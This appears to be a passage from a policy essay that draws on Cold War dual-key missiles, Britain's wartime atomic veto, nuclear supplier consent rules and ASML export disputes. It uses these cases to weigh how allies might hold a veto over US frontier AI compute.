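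NATO's council had even less influence, although its approval was technically necessary. *The other missiles of October* (Nash, 1997) quotes briefing papers in which the administration planned to meet its obligation without giving the council a chance for "divisive discussion or action". The council decided that the removal was an accomplished fact and needed no approval. Dismantling began on 1 April 1963, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April.

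Nash criticizes how Washington treated its allies, but he also lists benefits. Submarines were much harder to destroy than missiles on open launch pads, Italy and Turkey received conventional weapons, and the trade may have helped to prevent a world war. Still, the United States easily replaced weapons that allies could veto with weapons that they couldn't, without having to break a lock or forge an order. That is worrying for anyone designing an allied key, because an American president who disliked the lock on one cluster could likewise move the work to a cluster without one.

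### A promise without a lock

Britain had another form of consent, which covered American forces at bases in Britain and involved no device. In 1951 the two governments agreed that the use of those bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances" at the time. This agreement covered only what the Americans did from British soil, so it was much narrower than the wartime Quebec Agreement, which had required British consent before any use of the atomic bomb against another country. The Thor agreement later borrowed the 1951 wording.

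Officials still had to work out how a prime minister and a president would make such a decision with bombers already on their way. Two senior diplomats, Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean, drew up a procedure in June 1958. It covered American nuclear forces in Britain and British forces with American warheads, according to the history *A matter of joint decision*, and later leaders updated and reaffirmed it. A British planning paper from the period, headed *AIDE MEMOIRE*, argues that the decision had to fit between the first radar warning and the attack, because intelligence might give no earlier notice. It adds that ballistic missiles would shorten that time further and require different arrangements.

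George Ward, the air minister, told the Commons in January 1959 that the British and American leaders would launch a Thor only if the facts were "indisputably clear" (Hansard 1959). But planners came to expect about four minutes' radar warning of a missile attack, and a Thor took 15 minutes to launch. A joint decision that waited for radar warning would have come too late to launch the missiles before the attack arrived.

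In 1983, shortly before the first American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common, west of London, Britain publicly debated whether it needed a physical veto over their launch. The United States would own the missiles and American crews would operate them. Critics, including David Owen of the Social Democratic Party and some Conservatives, wanted a physical dual key like the one on Thor. They argued that a lock would stop a president who, in a hurry, might ignore an understanding. Washington was willing to provide a dual key if Britain bought the missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government decided that this was not worth the money, and said that the joint-decision understanding already meant that no nuclear weapon would be launched from British territory without the prime minister's agreement.

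No president ever asked to fire a nuclear weapon from Britain, so it is hard to say who was right. In 1983 the United States offered to accept a British lock on missiles that Britain owned, as it had with Thor. Otherwise, Britain would have to trust the American government. By that standard, allies would have a weak claim to a lock on data centres that belong to Microsoft or Amazon. MacAskill's milder suggestion, that each country own a share of the chips and have the right to destroy its own, is closer to the 1983 offer.

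### Refusals of bases and airspace

Governments have had to answer real requests to use their bases and airspace for conventional attacks. They have sometimes said no.

| Operation | What the allies answered | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Air raid on Libya, 1986 | Britain let bombers take off from its bases; France and Spain refused them their airspace | Flew around France and Spain, about 1,300 miles further each way |
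| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from Turkey | Sent its main ground force in from Kuwait |
| Bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | Britain said it had received no request | Flew bombers from Missouri and back, refuelling in the air |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Britain withheld its bases from the first strikes, then allowed limited use against Iranian missile sites; Spain barred the use of its bases | Began the strikes without them |

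An ally that controls something useful can attach conditions to its use. In 1986 Thatcher questioned the Reagan administration about its targets and legal case before agreeing to the raid as an act of self-defence. In 2026 the British government similarly used its consent to limit the kind of attack that American aircraft could launch from British bases.

In March 2003, the Turkish parliament voted on a government motion to approve the American request. The motion failed even though 264 members voted for it and 250 against, because it needed a majority of everyone present and another 19 abstained. The abstentions had the same effect as votes against. If a consent key required approval from a set number of allies, an undecided ally would likewise have the same effect as one that refused.

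None of these refusals stopped the American operation. The United States had aircraft carriers, tanker aircraft and other host countries, though a refusal meant using more time and fuel and having fewer military options. The aircraft in the 2025 raid needed no ally's permission to take off. An ally can make an attack harder if the attacker needs its territory, but the United States has been reducing that need for decades.

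### Missiles abroad and clusters at home

Britain had a strong veto over Thor launches mainly because the missiles stood on British airfields, the RAF owned them, and British crews had to fuel and launch them. The key itself had little to do with it. Even if the United States had abandoned the agreement, the Americans on site would still have needed British crews to launch a missile. Turkey signed a similar agreement but had much less control because its own people did not operate the missiles.

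An ally with a key to a cluster in Texas would have none of these supports. An American company would own the machines, American technicians would run them, and American police would guard the gate. The ally's control would consist of a secret number in a vault at home and the engineering that makes the chips require it. A president who decided to seize the clusters would already have them within reach.

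Refusing consent would also be different for a compute cluster. A nuclear missile can serve its purpose for years without being launched, so an ally could withhold launch consent every day without making the missile less useful. The key holders never had to approve a real launch. A cluster's key holders would have to keep approving ordinary work and recognise the one day when they should refuse. The dual-key arrangements gave allies no experience of making that judgment.

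In one respect the allies would be in the position of the United States in Turkey, trying to control a dangerous machine inside another country. When relations with Turkey soured in October 2019, Americans again asked whether the 50 or so nuclear weapons at Incirlik Air Base were safe, even though the United States had designed the weapons, held the codes and kept its own personnel beside them. The National Security Archive (2019) traces this worry back almost to the first deployments there in 1959. Allies could copy part of this arrangement by posting officers in American data centres, like the American officers on the RAF's airfields. They could watch for unusual work and might be able to disable equipment, but they would be few, and they could stay only as long as the host government let them.

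A cluster on allied soil would be much closer to the Thor arrangement, because the host government would control the site and the staff as well as the key. If the host refused to allow a job, though, a president could still run it at home.

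## What became of Britain's right to consent to use of the atomic bomb?

In 1943 Britain gained the right to veto any American use of the atomic bomb against another country. In July 1945 it consented to the bombing of Japan, and in January 1948 it gave up the right. This right is the closest precedent for an allied veto over frontier compute because, unlike Britain's key to the Thor missiles, it covered the leading state's own most powerful weapon wherever American forces might use it.

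### The bargain of 1943

President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, they promised never to use the bomb against each other and added that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the joint work and settle questions about the agreement. They did not specify how one side should ask for consent, how soon the other had to answer, or what would follow a refusal.

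Britain had approved its own bomb project in 1941. Under the agreement, it pooled its scientists and research with the American project, left the huge production plants to the United States, and let the president decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war. A speaker in the Commons later complained that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard (1951)).

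Britain wanted the veto partly because it feared that if the United States used the bomb in Europe, an enemy might strike back at Britain, which was much closer than the United States was. Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, gave senators this explanation in 1947, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*.

### Consent without a debate

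The American request for Britain's views reached London on 30 April 1945 through Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the committee. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, then discussed the proper form for giving consent, according to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009). Churchill took 19 days to answer Anderson's first note and another 28 to return the draft orders, so he had the papers for 47 of the 65 days between the request and the formal consent. He initialled the final version on 1 July.

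Wilson told the committee on 4 July that his government agreed to the use of the bomb. The committee "took note", according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, and turned to what the two governments should disclose about the weapon. Britain had attached no conditions and named no target, so its consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any other Japanese city. It had also approved a weapon that was not tested until 12 days after the meeting.

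Hardly anyone in London knew enough to object, because Churchill had kept the project secret. He had refused to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests to tell them. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in late July and was in office when the bombs fell, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

The three advisers who knew most were uneasy. Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the US secretary of war on his own initiative and suggested giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wrote in March 1945 that Britain could not intervene in the American debate, but he expected the Americans to propose some form of international control before using the weapon. In Hymans's account, none of them proposed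 that Britain refuse consent.

In March 1944, when Britain had more influence than it did a year later, Anderson urged Churchill to study international control of atomic energy and to consider inviting the Soviet Union to help design it. Churchill refused then and again in April. In May he told Cherwell, speaking of the Americans, that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us". In September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Roosevelt rejected international control in a secret memorandum that also raised the possibility of using the bomb against Japan.

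Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote the British official histories, thought Britain was too weak in the Pacific war to do anything but accept the American decision, and that it hoped ready consent would help preserve the partnership after the war. Hymans argues that Churchill did not understand how much the bomb would change until 22 July, when he read the full report of the test. Hymans points out that on 18 July Churchill was still pressing President Truman to soften the surrender terms for Japan, which he is unlikely to have done if he believed he had no say. But Cherwell did believe that Britain had little say, so the official historians' explanation fits at least one of the people involved.

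The disagreement matters for AI because it bears on whether a better procedure would help. A rule requiring several informed ministers to decide could have made a difference if Churchill misjudged the weapon and silenced the people who might have corrected him, but not if Britain was simply too weak to refuse.

It is also unclear whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing. The Americans had chosen the target by June, and Churchill Archive's *Winston Churchill the atomic bomb* describes their request for consent as more a courtesy than a recognised obligation, because the agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. Still, his government did ask, and a refusal would have forced him to call off the attack or disregard the agreement.

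### Congress learns of the veto

After the war the three governments tried to replace the Quebec Agreement. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The next month the Combined Policy Committee ordered a new text in the form of an executive agreement, which a president can make without Senate approval (U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*).

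That attempt failed in the spring of 1946. American officials argued that the United Nations Charter would require the United States to register any new agreement, and they feared that publicity would damage the UN talks on international control. Britain, meanwhile, wanted help building reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover the design and operation of such plants, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee asked King to take a strong position on what the phrase meant, but King declined.

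Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the McMahon Act that summer. The act barred American officials from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. It did not cancel Britain's veto under the agreement, but it cut off much of the information Britain had expected from the partnership.

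*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes how members of Congress found out in two stages. On 5 May 1947 the commission told Congress's joint committee on atomic energy that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain. A week later Dean Acheson, Lovett's predecessor at the State Department, told the committee about Britain's veto. Republican senators Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, were outraged. In August Hickenlooper wrote to the secretary of state, George Marshall, that the agreement was "intolerable".

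Even the U.S. cabinet was unsure what the country had promised. In September James Forrestal, soon to be secretary of defence, asked whether the "alleged" agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt was still binding. A State Department official replied that the government admitted the wartime agreements were valid but had never taken a firm position on whether they still applied (U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*).

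### Uranium, aid and the end of the veto

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans badly needed. Its own atomic programme had barely begun, so its share of the Congo ore had grown into a stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Hewlett and Duncan report that without that stockpile and Britain's share of future ore, American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity. Britain also had influence with Belgium and with South Africa, which seemed likely to become the main source of ore.

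Britain was short of money, and Vandenberg and Hickenlooper wanted it to give up its Congo ore in return for American financial help. Marshall's chief planner, George Kennan, objected that the American government would face severe criticism if anyone learned that it was trading relief for uranium, and the cabinet secretaries agreed to keep the two matters separate.

The separation did not last long. The administration needed Vandenberg's support for the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to rebuild Europe. In November 1947 he said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the coming talks failed to end the veto and move the uranium (Forrestal). On 6 December Lovett telegraphed Marshall that concern in Congress had forced the department to bring the talks forward (Lovett, in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*). Four days later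 he gave British and Canadian diplomats much the same reason for the hurry, so he didn't need to threaten them himself.

The British fought much harder for their uranium than for their veto. When Acheson asked Roger Makins, a British diplomat, early in 1947 about cancelling the consent clause, Makins saw no objection if it was part of a larger settlement. The British negotiators were told in advance that the Americans wanted to drop the wartime agreements, and the proposal did not surprise them. But when the talks opened in December, they had orders not to ship any of the uranium stockpile, and they had to go back to London before they could give way.

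The three governments settled the matter on 7 January 1948 in a document called the modus vivendi, a diplomatic term for a temporary working arrangement. British and Canadian officials disliked the name because diplomats mostly used it for adversaries forced to get along, but the American official who suggested it privately thought it was accurate.

| | What the modus vivendi changed |
|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | The consent clause lapsed, and nothing replaced it |
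| Uranium | The United States got all Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and could draw on Britain's stockpile if it needed more |
| Information | The three countries would exchange it in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed |
| Joint bodies | The Combined Policy Committee and the joint agency for buying ore continued |

The negotiators recorded the settlement as minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, so they did not have to register it with the United Nations. Lovett told the joint committee of Congress that the settlement was not a treaty and needed no Senate approval, and that "all embarrassing political provisions" were gone (Lovett, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). No legislature voted on the secret agreement between two leaders that created the veto, or on the secret committee minutes that ended it.

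### What Britain got instead

The nine areas of information included health and safety, research uses of radioactive isotopes, and the design of power reactors that run on natural uranium. Lovett called the exchange "heavily loaded in our favor", because the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. Britain was also freed from the clause that had let the president decide its share of commercial benefits. The Quebec Agreement's consent requirement had bound both countries, so Britain would no longer need American consent to use a bomb of its own, which it had been working on since about the autumn of 1946.

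The United States received the uranium as agreed, but even the information it had promised Britain came slowly. In the summer of 1948, three American scientists reported that Britain had designed its new reactors mainly to make plutonium. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to stop the exchange of data on reactor materials. Lovett answered that the Americans had always assumed Britain would build weapons, and that the British were keeping their side of the uranium bargain. The commission outvoted Strauss, but Arneson later conceded that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked, mainly because of the McMahon Act.

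The modus vivendi did not even entitle Britain to advance notice of an atomic attack. Vandenberg had said beforehand that he would accept no duty to consult another country. The issue arose again on 30 November 1950, when Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington, and Truman assured him privately that he would not use it without consulting Britain. Truman's advisers objected, and in the published statement he said only that he wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to its use. Britain regained some control only through the narrower 1951 understanding on bases in Britain.

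### What a treaty on AI compute could avoid

Secrecy is the easiest problem for a treaty to avoid. Because Roosevelt told so few people about his promise, his successors weren't sure what he had promised, and Congress, unaware of the partnership, passed a law that undermined it. If the Senate openly approved an allied veto, a later president could not plausibly call it an "alleged" agreement. But a public treaty would also be harder to get. If Roosevelt's promise had been public in 1943, Vandenberg could have fought the veto, and he might well have won.

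A treaty could also avoid relying on a contribution that allies make only once. By 1945 the Americans had what they needed from British science, and Britain could not take it back. But they needed a constant supply of uranium, which still gave Britain bargaining power in 1947. Some allies have similar power over AI because they control chokepoints, links in the chip supply chain that other countries cannot quickly replace. A treaty could state that supplies of chipmaking machines and parts will stop if Washington disables the keys. Existing clusters would keep running, but a government that needs new chips every year would have to take the threat seriously.

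Even an ally with bargaining power could choose to trade away its veto. Britain used its uranium to obtain information and goodwill, and gave up its veto in the process. After ten uneventful years, a veto meant to prevent a power grab might seem just as dispensable, especially if Washington offered early access to a new model in exchange. The treaty could make such a trade harder by requiring most of the veto holders to agree before any of them could give up its veto. In 1948 the United States had to persuade only the British government, and according to Lovett, the Canadians had spoken in favor of the American side in London.

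Vandenberg's threat worked because Britain needed American aid, and neither the Quebec Agreement nor any other treaty could remove that dependence. The United States could put the same pressure on an ally that relies on it for defence or cloud computing, so the choice of key holders matters more here than the wording of the agreement.

The United States never broke the consent clause. It asked for Britain's consent in 1945 and negotiated its way out of the clause in 1948. But American crews flew the bombs to Japan in American aircraft, and Britain could not have stopped them if Truman had ignored a refusal. A chip that needs an allied signature to run would solve that problem for AI compute, if the engineering worked. If the bomb had needed a British code, Churchill would presumably have supplied it in July 1945, and Attlee's government might have obtained better terms for removing the lock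 three years later.

Hardware would therefore protect an allied key against a president who cheats, but it wouldn't stop a prime minister from approving a request without examining it. In 1945 one man gave Britain's consent, and it had no expiry date. To guard against careless approval, the treaty could require each key holder to name several officials who must decide together, give them their own technical advisers, and make every approval expire.

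## Which way do vetoes over shared technology usually run?

Britain's veto over the atomic bomb was unusual because the weaker partner held it over the stronger partner's finished weapon. Vetoes that have lasted for decades mostly belong to suppliers. A country that sells reactors, uranium or chips can make the buyer agree to get permission before doing certain things with them. In nuclear trade this right is called prior consent, and it usually gives Washington a veto over its allies. But uranium exporters such as Australia and Canada hold similar rights over material inside the United States.

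### Prior consent in American law

Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries whose governments have signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list the nine conditions the law sets for a partner without nuclear weapons. The partner must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its civil nuclear material. It may not use anything it receives to make a nuclear bomb or for any other military purpose, and the United States can demand its goods back if the partner tests a nuclear bomb.

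The partner also needs American consent before it passes the material to another country, enriches it or reprocesses it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce material for a weapon. The consent requirement also covers material the United States never shipped. For example, an ally that uses Australian uranium in a reactor supplied by the United States needs American consent to reprocess the used fuel.

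Congress has 90 days of session to review an agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. A standard agreement doesn't by itself permit a partner to enrich or reprocess American material, which requires a further approval called a subsequent arrangement, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* explains. The US energy secretary must publish a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, then wait at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the secretary must also report to two congressional committees. For newer plants, the main test is whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the partner could turn the material into a bomb.

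In a typical case, Australia wanted to send 186 used fuel assemblies from its research reactor in Sydney to France for reprocessing (Federal Register, 2025). They contained about four kilograms of plutonium subject to US conditions, so two friendly governments needed US approval for the transfer.

### Japan's advance consent and Europe's resistance

Japan made the first request under these rules in August 1978, when it asked to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States approved, and the two governments made similar arrangements for the next ten years. A new agreement in July 1988 gave Japan advance consent for 30 years of used fuel shipments to Europe. That October, a separate approval let it bring the separated plutonium home by sea for 30 years. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the arrangement was controversial, but Congress did not block it. The agreement reached its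 thirtieth year in 2018 and now continues until one side ends it.

Advance consent let Japan plan its fuel supply without worrying about the next American administration, but the United States gave up deciding on each shipment. Allies with a key to AI compute would be tempted to give advance consent too, to avoid approving routine jobs every day. That would in effect turn a consent key into a stop key, because an ally that had approved a whole class of jobs in advance would have to withdraw its approval during a coup.

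South Korea wanted similar freedom to enrich and reprocess. Its 2015 agreement left the question to a joint commission, so the United States kept its veto.

Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, resisted longest. Its original 1958 agreement gave Washington no right to approve reprocessing inside the Community. In 1978 Congress made such rights a condition of nuclear exports and told the president to renegotiate existing agreements. The Europeans saw no reason to change theirs before it expired at the end of 1995. The law let exports to Euratom continue under an exception, which presidents of both parties renewed year after year. The new agreement, signed in November 1995, gave the United States consent rights, but it also gave the Europeans advance consent to reprocess in their own plants. Euratom could resist for 17 years largely because it had its own enrichment and reprocessing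 plants.

### Australian uranium in American plants

Australia adopted its conditions on uranium exports in 1977, after a public inquiry into uranium mining. *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*, published by the foreign ministry, says buyers need Australian consent to pass the uranium to a third country, enrich it to 20% or more, or reprocess it. They may not use it for any military purpose, including submarine reactors, depleted-uranium munitions and producing tritium for nuclear weapons. Canada attaches similar conditions to its own uranium.

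These conditions also bind countries that have nuclear weapons. The United States took 40% of Australia's uranium exports in 2023, according to ASNO, Australia's nuclear safeguards office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* reports that under a 2010 agreement, neither country may enrich the other's uranium to 20% or more unless both agree.

Australia tracks quantities of its exported uranium rather than individual atoms, because processing plants mix uranium from many countries and the atoms are identical. *Australia's uranium*, a report by the Australian parliament's House Standing Committee on Industry and Resources, describes the system. Plant operators label each batch with the country whose conditions apply to it. If 30% of the uranium going into a plant is Australian, 30% of what comes out counts as Australian. Companies can also swap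 labels. For example, an American company with Australian uranium in France and a German company with South African uranium in the United States can exchange both the uranium and the labels on paper, which avoids two sea voyages.

Each partner country reports its holdings to ASNO, which checks the reports against one another and against the amount of plutonium each type of reactor should produce. At the end of 2023, ASNO's accounts showed 238,741 tonnes of nuclear material abroad under Australian conditions, including 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium. The United States tracks such material on its own soil in a national database, partly to show its partners that it is complying, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

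Critics told the Australian committee that this accounting is "virtual", and that imported uranium could free a buyer's own uranium for weapons. ASNO replied that mixing Australian uranium with unrestricted uranium doesn't increase the unrestricted amount. That reply addresses the criticism of the accounting, but not the concern about substitution. Allied conditions that covered only a share of American compute would allow the same kind of substitution.

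### An enrichment plant that American weapons makers can't use

Suppliers of technology can also restrict what a stronger state does on its own soil. Urenco, a company owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, enriches uranium at a plant in New Mexico with European technology. The United States has promised Britain, Germany and the Netherlands that the plant's output will be used only for peaceful purposes. World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question* calls the plant "absolutely off-limits to the American military".

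The restriction matters because the United States needs enriched uranium to make tritium, a gas that increases the power of its nuclear weapons. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the country must keep replenishing its supply. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) found that the department had continued to make tritium only with "unobligated" uranium, which is free of peaceful-use promises to other countries. The last American plant that could enrich such uranium had closed in 2013.

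The government is now using its stocks of enriched uranium, which should last until the 2040s. It is also pursuing three projects to enrich more, which are estimated to cost about $140 billion through 2105, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). It could presumably have saved much of that money by using the plant in New Mexico, which has no foreign-controlled lock and which American police could easily reach.

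This is the best evidence that the United States will obey an allied condition on its own territory, even when its most important weapons are involved. But the legal duty is less clear than the practice. GAO examined three agreements on foreign enrichment technology and found that only one mentions tritium. American officials had their own reason to read the others strictly, since they didn't want to encourage other countries to use purchased uranium for military purposes. A president planning to seize power would have no such reason to respect a condition on AI. The United States also had large stocks to fall back on, so it has not yet had to choose between keeping its promise and maintaining its warheads.

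### Has a supplier ever refused?

Documented cases of Australia or Canada refusing an individual request are hard to find, and there is no well-known case of either refusing the United States. Buyers may avoid asking for things they expect the supplier to reject. Outsiders may also not hear of an Australian refusal because Australia settles the practical details with each partner in a confidential arrangement, according to DFAT's *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*.

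Some refusals are set in advance. A presentation by an official at the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (Robertson 2016, *Australia*) lists which countries may reprocess Australian nuclear material. France and Britain may reprocess it, and Japan and India may do so in approved plants. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates may not, and most other countries need Australia's written consent.

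Canada went further at the start of 1977, when it suspended uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan while it negotiated tighter safeguards with them. It had demanded tighter safeguards from its customers after India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Shipments resumed about a year later, after Canada had won new terms. Canada was willing to lose business with close allies, but it used its control over future deliveries rather than a veto over what buyers did with uranium they already had.

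Australia's conditions became less burdensome over time. In 1977 the government required consent for any reprocessing. In late 1980 it offered advance consent for reprocessing meant to produce energy or manage used fuel, and it later gave it to Euratom, France, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Safeguards Policy*. Richard Broinowski, an academic critic, told the House committee that such changes had weakened the safeguards to please customers and mining companies. ASNO replied that it gives advance consent only where it would have approved each request anyway, and that it can withdraw it at any time.

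ASNO is right about the legal position, but a right to withdraw consent is worth little if the government would never dare to use it. A supplier can obtain a consent right because a buyer will accept conditions on something it needs, but that doesn't mean the supplier will ever use the right against a powerful customer.

### Washington's veto over allied compute

The United States is also the supplier in most of the AI chip trade. Exporters need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and a buyer may need permission to resell them, much as a nuclear partner needs permission to pass on uranium. The United States applies these rules to many chips made abroad with American software or machinery, including chips from Taiwanese factories.

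In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to make this a worldwide system. Its "diffusion rule" set limits on how much AI computing power most countries could import. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt, but NATO members Poland and Portugal were not. American cloud companies that wanted a general licence to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

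The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and turned first to deals with individual countries. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that included a very large AI campus and up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan thinks the abandoned rule still showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. Egan also reports that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American compute.

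An export licence gives the United States less control over AI chips than prior consent gives it over nuclear fuel. Once the chips are running in Warsaw, the US government does not normally get to approve each training run. But Poland will want better chips in a few years, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

### What a Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese condition would look like

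Allies could try to attach similar conditions to what they supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits on the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government could license exports of these machines on condition that chipmakers sell the resulting chips only to clusters with an allied key. The condition would apply to every chip made with the machines, just as Urenco's applies to all the uranium enriched in New Mexico. South Korea could attach a condition to the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan to the chips its factories make.

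Chips would be easier to track than uranium because each can have its own serial number. Unlike uranium, they can also contain a lock. If Petrie's design for a licensed chip worked, a factory in Taiwan could build the allies' public keys into the circuits before the chips reached the United States. A supplier would then have a technical way to enforce its veto, in addition to a promise. But it would still need the cooperation of the American companies that design most of the chips, and those companies are subject to American law.

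Allied governments can refuse to export sensitive equipment, but none currently has a standing right to approve what American companies do with a finished AI cluster. Nuclear suppliers could build on a widely accepted rule that civil material must not go into bombs, and India's nuclear test had shown what could happen without stricter controls. Governments have no comparable rule against using AI to seize power, and such a use would be hard to define in a contract for memory chips.

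The supply chain is another obstacle. A Dutch machine may go to a Taiwanese factory, which makes a chip for an American designer, who sells it to a data centre in Texas. Every government along the way would have to pass on the Dutch condition or at least tolerate it. Australia has managed something like this for uranium, but it needed 25 agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan.

The United States could also respond to an ally's conditions with its own. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helped Washington press the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. South Korea also has less leverage because the American company Micron makes fast memory for AI chips too.

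A new condition would normally apply only to new sales, which would leave existing clusters exempt. In 1977, Japan argued that uranium it had already bought from Australia should not come under Australia's new rules. Australia accepted this, but a 1982 agreement extended the new rules to uranium supplied under the two countries' 1972 agreement. Allies could likewise start with new chips and try to bring in older clusters when the United States next wanted a better deal on supplies.

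## How free are allies to refuse the United States?

An ally can use a veto against the United States only if it can withstand American retaliation. No ally has held a veto over American compute, so the closest evidence comes from disputes in which the United States made demands of its allies over technology. The Netherlands gave in over chipmaking machines, as did Britain over the Chinese company Huawei. In 1982, however, European governments defied American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and the United States backed down.

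### Dutch machines under American rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urged its allies to do the same. It wanted the Dutch to restrict ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print less advanced chips than its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Dutch had already withdrawn ASML's licence to sell EUV machines to China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, according to Tech Policy Press. This time the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

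In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested that claim by interviewing senior former officials from both governments. ASML is a good test case because its machines are so hard to replace. If the Dutch could not use them to influence Washington, other middle powers probably can't influence it much with weaker chokepoints.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
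| October 2022 | The United States restricts its own equipment makers and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises immersion machines with Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Dutch require export licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over less advanced ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories |
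| September 2024 | The Dutch require licences for those machines too, which ends the American claim |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The United States has two ways to regulate a machine built in the Netherlands. Its "de minimis" rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually a quarter of the value. In October 2023 it cut that share to zero for the machines it was targeting, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under the rule. The foreign direct product rule, which it used in December 2024, covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. ASML can't easily escape either rule, because the light source for its EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego and its machines depend on chips that American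 companies design with American software.

The Dutch do seem to have won some concessions. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, and a senior US official publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. The Dutch controls came months after the deal, and new licences then let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26% to 45%. Encompass, a website on European affairs, argues that ASML gives Europe leverage because Washington has repeatedly had to negotiate for Dutch cooperation.

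Dylan concludes that the Dutch had much less influence than this suggests. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences for the more advanced machines soon after American officials complained about the shipments. Former US officials said they could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They waited mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. No former US official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

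That finding rests on a few weeks of interviews about decisions that were already several years old. Officials may prefer to remember their patience as loyalty to allies, and they had little reason to mention a threat that the Dutch never made. But several also said that they should have pushed harder and sooner, which they would be unlikely to say if they had feared a Dutch response. The interviews are better evidence about this dispute than about what the Dutch would risk in a more serious one, because a government might accept losses to stop a dictatorship in Washington that it would never accept to protect sales to China.

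The United States gave the Dutch time because the American officials negotiating with them believed in working with allies. This is also worrying for an allied veto, because a president who was seizing power might not share that belief.

Dylan gives three conditions for a middle power to have real leverage. It must control something the leading power can't easily replace, and cutting off access must hurt the leading power more than the middle power. It must also be able to withstand retaliation, including in other areas such as finance or defence, for long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets the first condition through ASML. It arguably fails the second, because halting deliveries would wreck the company. The third is doubtful too. An interviewee from the American side found it hard to see the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation, and another interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon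 would require more tolerance for risk than the Dutch had shown.

### Britain's reversal on Huawei

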